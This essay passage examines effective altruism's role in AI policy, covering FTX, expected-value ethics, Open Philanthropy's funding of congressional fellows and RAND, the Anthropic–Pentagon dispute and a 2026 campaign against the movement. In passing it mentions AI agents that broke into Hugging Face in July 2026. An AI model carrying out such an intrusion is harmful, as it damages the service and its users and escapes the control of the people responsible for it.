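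Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so maximizing expected value means always playing again. After ten rounds, the expected number is 1.22 Earths, but the chance that anything still exists is 0.51¹⁰, or about 1 in 840. Someone who follows this rule for long enough will almost certainly lose everything.

After Bankman-Fried's arrest, people asked if he had gambled with his customers' money in the same spirit. His colleague Caroline Ellison testified that he called himself a utilitarian and didn't think utilitarianism could justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal". This is the best evidence that philosophy contributed to the fraud. But after the collapse, Bankman-Fried told the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. He may not have been honest with either Ellison or Piper, and many people commit fraud without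 a moral theory to justify it.

Leading effective altruists had rejected this kind of reasoning before FTX failed. William MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022, that calculations that justify harm by its good consequences are almost never correct in practice, and that causing harm may be wrong even when it would bring about the best result. In September, Holden Karnofsky argued in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* that maximizing one thing is dangerous if you might be wrong about what matters, and that the movement depended on its members being more moderate than its ideas.

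Even a strict utilitarian should usually follow the rules, because the expected value of breaking them can depend on a risk that is easy to misjudge. Suppose that a fraud would raise $1 billion for charity if it succeeded and do $10 billion of harm if it failed. With a 5 percent chance of failure, its expected value is (0.95 × 1) − (0.05 × 10) = $0.45 billion, so it seems worthwhile. With a 10 percent chance, it has an expected loss of $0.1 billion. The person planning the fraud has a motive to underestimate that chance, and nobody else can correct the estimate because the plan is secret.

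This defence works less well when the stakes are astronomical. If cutting extinction risk by even one in a million is worth 100 million lives, it is easy to imagine a lie or theft that would pass the test. A utilitarian can reply that dishonesty also damages trust in people who work on extinction risk, and so may lower humanity's chances of survival. That is probably true, but it is a prediction, and a clever person can usually find a reason why it doesn't apply to the case at hand.

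People who want a firmer limit have to say that some acts are wrong even when they are expected to do more good than harm. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill argue that people ought to do what is best when enough is at stake, but only where no serious moral constraint, such as a ban on harming others, forbids it. Critics can fairly object that longtermist writing gives such constraints much less space than it gives the size of the future.

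The reasoning that can excuse fraud in the extreme case can also excuse secrecy. In January 2016, a month after OpenAI's launch, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk and others that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. He added that openness was useful for recruiting in the meantime. There was a serious safety argument for keeping dangerous research private, but OpenAI did not tell the public or its recruits until later that it expected to do so.

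High stakes can also make almost any expense look small. A charity in the movement bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, for about £15 million to hold conferences, and by 2024 it was trying to sell the house. Supporters had argued that owning a venue could be cheaper than renting. They may have been right, but GiveWell would not have accepted such an untested forecast from a charity seeking money for malaria nets.

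Bankman-Fried's wealth may have made the movement's leaders slower to doubt him. Time reported in 2023 that several people had warned some of them about his conduct as early as 2018, long before the movement celebrated him. An outside law firm later found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud, but leaders who didn't know could still have been too trusting of a major donor.

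Belsunces Gonçalves similarly argues that longtermism lets investors present extreme risk-taking as an ethical duty, when others might see it as a gamble with other people's futures. This criticism is fairest when the risk falls on people who never agreed to it, as it did on FTX's customers.

### Does talk of extinction help sell AI?

Nick Frosst, a former Google employee who co-founded the language model company Cohere, told the New York Times in 2025 that the technology that companies were building was not sufficient to reach AGI, because predicting the next word is very different from what people do. If he is right, warnings about superintelligence lead customers and investors to overestimate the product. Academics call this "criti-hype", criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its technology but presents them as reasons for fear.

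Frosst has a commercial interest in this too, since Cohere sells more modest systems and gains if buyers stop waiting for AGI. His argument was also stronger in 2025 than it is now. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from the same line of technology, and people had to deal with the attack regardless of how the models worked. The attack makes it harder to dismiss a system's dangerous behaviour on the grounds that the system began by predicting words, though it doesn't prove that AGI is near.

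Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in 2023 that some large companies were encouraging fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with free, open models. Sam Altman had asked the Senate that May for an agency to license the most powerful systems. Rules with a fixed cost favour large companies. If compliance costs $10 million a year, it takes 10 percent of revenue at a company that earns $100 million and 0.05 percent at one that earns $20 billion.

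The details of a rule can remove this advantage. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required safety plans only for models that cost more than $100 million to train, which would have exempted almost every start-up. If the big companies had wanted strict rules to keep out rivals, they should have welcomed the bill, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed it. OpenAI had also lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act, according to a 2023 report in Time. Regardless of what their leaders said about extinction, these companies behaved like businesses that wanted light rules.

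That counts against Ng's theory but doesn't rule out a more complicated one. A company can talk about distant catastrophe, which requires little of it, while resisting rules that would apply this year. Bristow and colleagues note that a story about existential risk can benefit companies even when the people telling it are sincere. But hype can't explain where the fear came from, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom were warning about superintelligence years before companies had chatbots to sell.

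Some critics share the fear that AI could cause human extinction but think the people warning about it have done a poor job of persuading others. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a Transformer article about a protest outside Anthropic's office, argues that the field may need a much broader base of supporters to achieve its goals. Many of the people it would have to recruit worry more about their jobs than about extinction.

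## Why did the movement become a political target?

Bordelon (2023) revealed in a Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that in the autumn of 2023 Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen people who advised Congress, federal agencies and think tanks on AI. Many critics at the time feared that the movement would help the largest AI companies. When the argument that followed reached the White House in 2026, the Trump administration had nearly the opposite fear, that the movement would hold those companies back.

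### Fellows in Congress

The money for the advisers went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy effectively created in 2022. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Horizon chose people who knew about AI or biosecurity and paid them while they worked in a government office or think tank. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows non-profits to do this, so a senator who couldn't afford an AI specialist could have one free of charge.

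Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for help with AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to get a licence before working on advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said there was a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and its fellows could help write laws affecting both companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought licences would protect the biggest companies from competition.

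Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, said it did not select people for their views on long-term risk. But in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, and that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The programme probably welcomed people who shared that interest but did not require it.

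Levine also argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden only companies rich enough to build them, though a company trying to catch up with OpenAI would also need a licence. Jack Clark of Anthropic, one of the companies that critics expected to benefit, had opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners."

### RAND and Biden's AI order

The RAND Corporation, a think tank that has advised the American government since the 1940s, received $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend the money. He had worked on technology policy in Joe Biden's White House and had long-standing ties to effective altruism. That September he became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but he had left the post by the end of the year, according to VentureBeat.

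In April a RAND scientist, Jeff Alstott, emailed a licensing proposal to members of another policy network. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the proposal wasn't final.

Biden signed an executive order on AI in October, and Politico reported in December that RAND had helped write it. A later letter to RAND, available on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, cites Politico's finding that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section on safety and security. The letter also points out that the order contains all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress. RAND described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

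*The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), an interview with Bordelon, reports that some RAND employees worried it had become a vehicle for the movement's ideas. Liberty Nation quotes an AI researcher who told Politico that RAND had gone from technical assistance to an "influence operation." RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said its job was to do research and share it, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). He had earlier denied that funders could influence RAND's conclusions.

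The drafts are good evidence that RAND shaped the order. The six matching recommendations are weaker evidence, because other experts were asking for similar measures that year. RAND's influence does not mean that Open Philanthropy dictated the text, since a funder can affect policy simply by paying for more people to study the dangers it cares about. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat that officials had tracked AI's risks long before effective altruists came to Washington and were not being duped.

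The same 1970 law later came up in a dispute about Biden's advisers. In the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, Biden's former AI adviser Ben Buchanan says he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Donald Trump had also used the law to hire AI experts. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in January 2025, so RAND's drafts had little lasting legal effect.

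### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Conservatives were attacking the movement before Anthropic quarreled with the military. By December 2025 the Daily Caller News Foundation had published a commentary warning that America would lose its lead in technology if effective altruists set the pace of AI development. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar, says that groups tied to the movement form a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation.

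The dispute began over a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human control. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a Friday deadline for the company to drop these limits. If it refused, it would lose the contract and he would designate it a supply chain risk, which could drive away other customers. Trump then said federal agencies should stop using Anthropic's technology.

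Albergotti (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job* that the White House was looking for a way to ease tensions when a memo leaked in March in which Dario Amodei called Trump a petty dictator. Amodei apologised the next day, but the administration was furious. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said he did not want Lockheed Martin to design weapons with Claude because Anthropic was too attached to its own "policy preferences."

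Forlini reports that Hegseth accused Anthropic of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to force the military into submission. The Dossier, a partisan newsletter, similarly portrays the dispute as an attempt by effective altruists to set rules for the government in *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control*. But Anthropic's stated reasons had little to do with the movement. It said that AI was not yet reliable enough to operate weapons alone and that no laws governed its use in mass surveillance.

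The Dossier makes a better point about consistency. Anthropic had just dropped its pledge to pause, citing competition, yet it would not relax its conditions for the army. One answer is that keeping the pledge might have lost it customers, while refusing Hegseth certainly put a large contract at risk, so commercial interest can't explain both decisions. Michael's objection also has some force, since an army doesn't want a supplier that can restrict how it fights, but that would apply to any supplier with such conditions, whatever its philosophy.

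### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The movement became a national target in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Amodei called for a slowdown. DataRepublican, who took part in what happened next, describes it in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*. Right-wing influencers on X suspected a campaign. One of them, Kevin Bass, traced the funding of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Others traced the funding of more groups and kept coming across the words "effective altruism."

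Officials soon took up the theme. Trump called fears about AI a hoax, and the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, according to Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026). Hegseth called it "defective altruism." ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) reports that Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. In his view, both let a small enlightened group restrict everyone else for their own good.

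Forlini sees the campaign as a way to discredit wider public anxiety before it led Congress to pass laws. The administration feared that a slowdown would help China and hurt the stock market. A small, mostly left-leaning group was easier to attack than everyone who was worried. The movement's main donors also already had enemies on the right. In February, Fox News' *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups* gave critics space to denounce Open Philanthropy's criminal justice reform grants, which had ended in 2021.

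### The memo in the White House

In the week of 21 September, a memo about the movement circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained a copy, report that a Trump political adviser who did not work at the White House wrote it. Singer writes in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that the memo's title presents it as opposition research, the material that campaigns collect to damage an opponent.

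The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living." The adviser named Dario Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, and called his ties to his sister Daniela and her husband, Holden Karnofsky, "the Anthropic knot." The memo also mentions Sam Bankman-Fried. It covers abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but does not directly connect Anthropic or Dario Amodei to any of these topics.

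Days later a separate brief reached Axios, just before Amodei was due to have dinner with Trump. Curi (2026), in *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner*, could not establish who wrote it. Its authors accused Amodei of "deep Democratic ties" and cited the Pentagon dispute as proof that he didn't trust the president. They also mocked him for claiming that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs as soon as this year. In May 2025 Amodei had warned that this could happen within one to five years, so it was too early to call him wrong.

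### Money, jobs and motives

Many of the factual claims about the movement, such as who paid or married whom, are correct. Critics usually go wrong when they infer secret intentions from those ties.

| Accusation | Facts that anyone can check | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| The movement bought influence in Washington | Open Philanthropy gave $15.5 million to RAND and $97 million to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | How different their advice would have been without the money |
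| The Amodeis are part of the movement | Daniela is married to Karnofsky, and Dario once lived with him and signed the 10 percent pledge | How far the movement's ideas decide what Anthropic does |
| Anthropic's outside testers are not independent | Moskovitz and Tuna put their Anthropic shares into a non-profit | Whether that money reaches METR or softens its findings |
| Effective altruists planned the summer's alarm | Two non-profits helped 1,300 lab employees publish a letter calling for a slowdown | Whether anyone planned a campaign in advance |

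The memo is right that Dario Amodei was an early supporter of the movement, but calling him a founder overstates his role, because other people started its organisations. The phrase "foreigners over citizens" distorts the movement's position, which is that their lives count equally. Equal treatment does send most of the money abroad, where it saves more lives, and a voter can reasonably object to that. The line about shrimp is the least fair, since animal welfare receives only a small share of the movement's money.

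Bass charges that the value of Moskovitz's Anthropic shares supports the people who judge Anthropic's safety. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* did not verify this. The shares could be worth about $7.7 billion, based on Forbes' upper estimate of the stake and Anthropic's valuation in May. Moskovitz replied that he does not personally benefit from them. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, though they let it use their models for free. There is a possible conflict of interest, but Bass would need to show that METR had treated Anthropic more gently than other labs.

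The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* makes the most detailed accusation of planning. It lists the former jobs, grants and political donations of people behind the employees' letter, and describes the result as premeditated. It also counts Jason Crawford as an effective altruist, though he is better known for promoting technological progress.

Links like these are hard to avoid in a field with so few donors. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a certain group joined a secret campaign, and then learns that one of the movement's donors has funded the group. If all groups in the campaign would have such a link, and 90 percent of AI safety groups outside it would too, the probability rises only to about 22 percent. An email setting out the plan would be much stronger evidence. The dates don't support the accusation either. OpenAI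 disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July, and the letter appeared a week later, but people who had expected such an incident for years could easily have been ready to respond to one they had no part in causing.

Opponents of AI regulation have donors too, so if a donation proved that a belief was insincere, neither side could be trusted. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, and Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave $50 million. The group is spending millions on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

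### How effective altruists replied

Singer at first thought the Pentagon's slogan was satire. He asks how an administration that created a Department of Government Efficiency can object to effective charity, and cites GiveWell's estimate that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives. He says the memo's author exaggerated Singer's importance and sought out his most controversial opinions without showing that they influenced the movement.

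Singer's view is useful because he has often criticised effective altruists for paying too much attention to extinction, and he denies ever having been an AI doomer. But he thinks AI could soon cause enormous harm without killing everyone, and that making the subject partisan will prevent the international cooperation needed to control AI.

Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism was more conciliatory. He told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes," and that the movement could explain them better. He saw the attention as an opportunity, Khaleej Times reports. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement had no leader or spokesperson, though he admitted that its story sometimes goes untold as a result.

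Robinson also said that global health has received much more money than AI for many years. That is true of the movement's giving as a whole and, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*, of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving so far. But Coefficient Giving's recent grants lean towards catastrophic risks, so a critic who looks only at those would get a different impression.

### Would people worry without the movement?

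Most Americans were uneasy about AI before the September campaign. Singer cites an Ipsos survey, published in March, in which 66 percent of adults agreed that AI development should slow down. Forlini reports a Politico poll in which 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi reports that the pollster David Shor found 64 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80 percent expected widespread job losses.

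People can tell a pollster that something is dangerous without caring much about it when they vote. Shor's respondents ranked AI 22nd out of 39 issues in importance, about level with crime. Its importance had risen as much in one week as in the previous year, but Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and the administration's attacks came within days of each other, so nobody can say how much of that rise the attacks caused.

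Few of these people could have learned their fears from an effective altruist, because the movement is so small. Alan Turing warned in the 1950s that machines might overtake us. Bill Gates recently said that AI could cause a billion deaths. Amy Kremer, a longtime Republican activist close to Trump's movement, chairs Humans First, which campaigns for AI regulation. The Dossier dismisses her as a figurehead because the group's founders worked at the Center for AI Safety, which has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. But Humans First has decided to recruit only conservative activists, so it presumably expects to find some who are worried about AI.

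The movement and its rationalist allies still influence what worried people read and whom they ask for advice. A book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares convinced Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, that AI is dangerous. When Soares met one member of Congress in September, about six others came in to ask how much time was left and what they should do. The movement's pioneers made AI risk a respectable subject years earlier than it might otherwise have become. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist once sceptical of the cause, told AFP that without them nobody would take the risk very seriously today, but that is too strong, because Turing and Hinton also warned about it.

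The research depends on the movement much more than public worry does. In 2023 Open Philanthropy supplied almost all the funding for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose experts testify to Congress. If the movement's donors stopped giving, the Hugging Face attack would still frighten people, but lawmakers would have fewer specialists to ask about it. They could hire their own, and Zwetsloot said in 2023 that he hoped the government would do so and that programmes like Horizon's would then be unnecessary.
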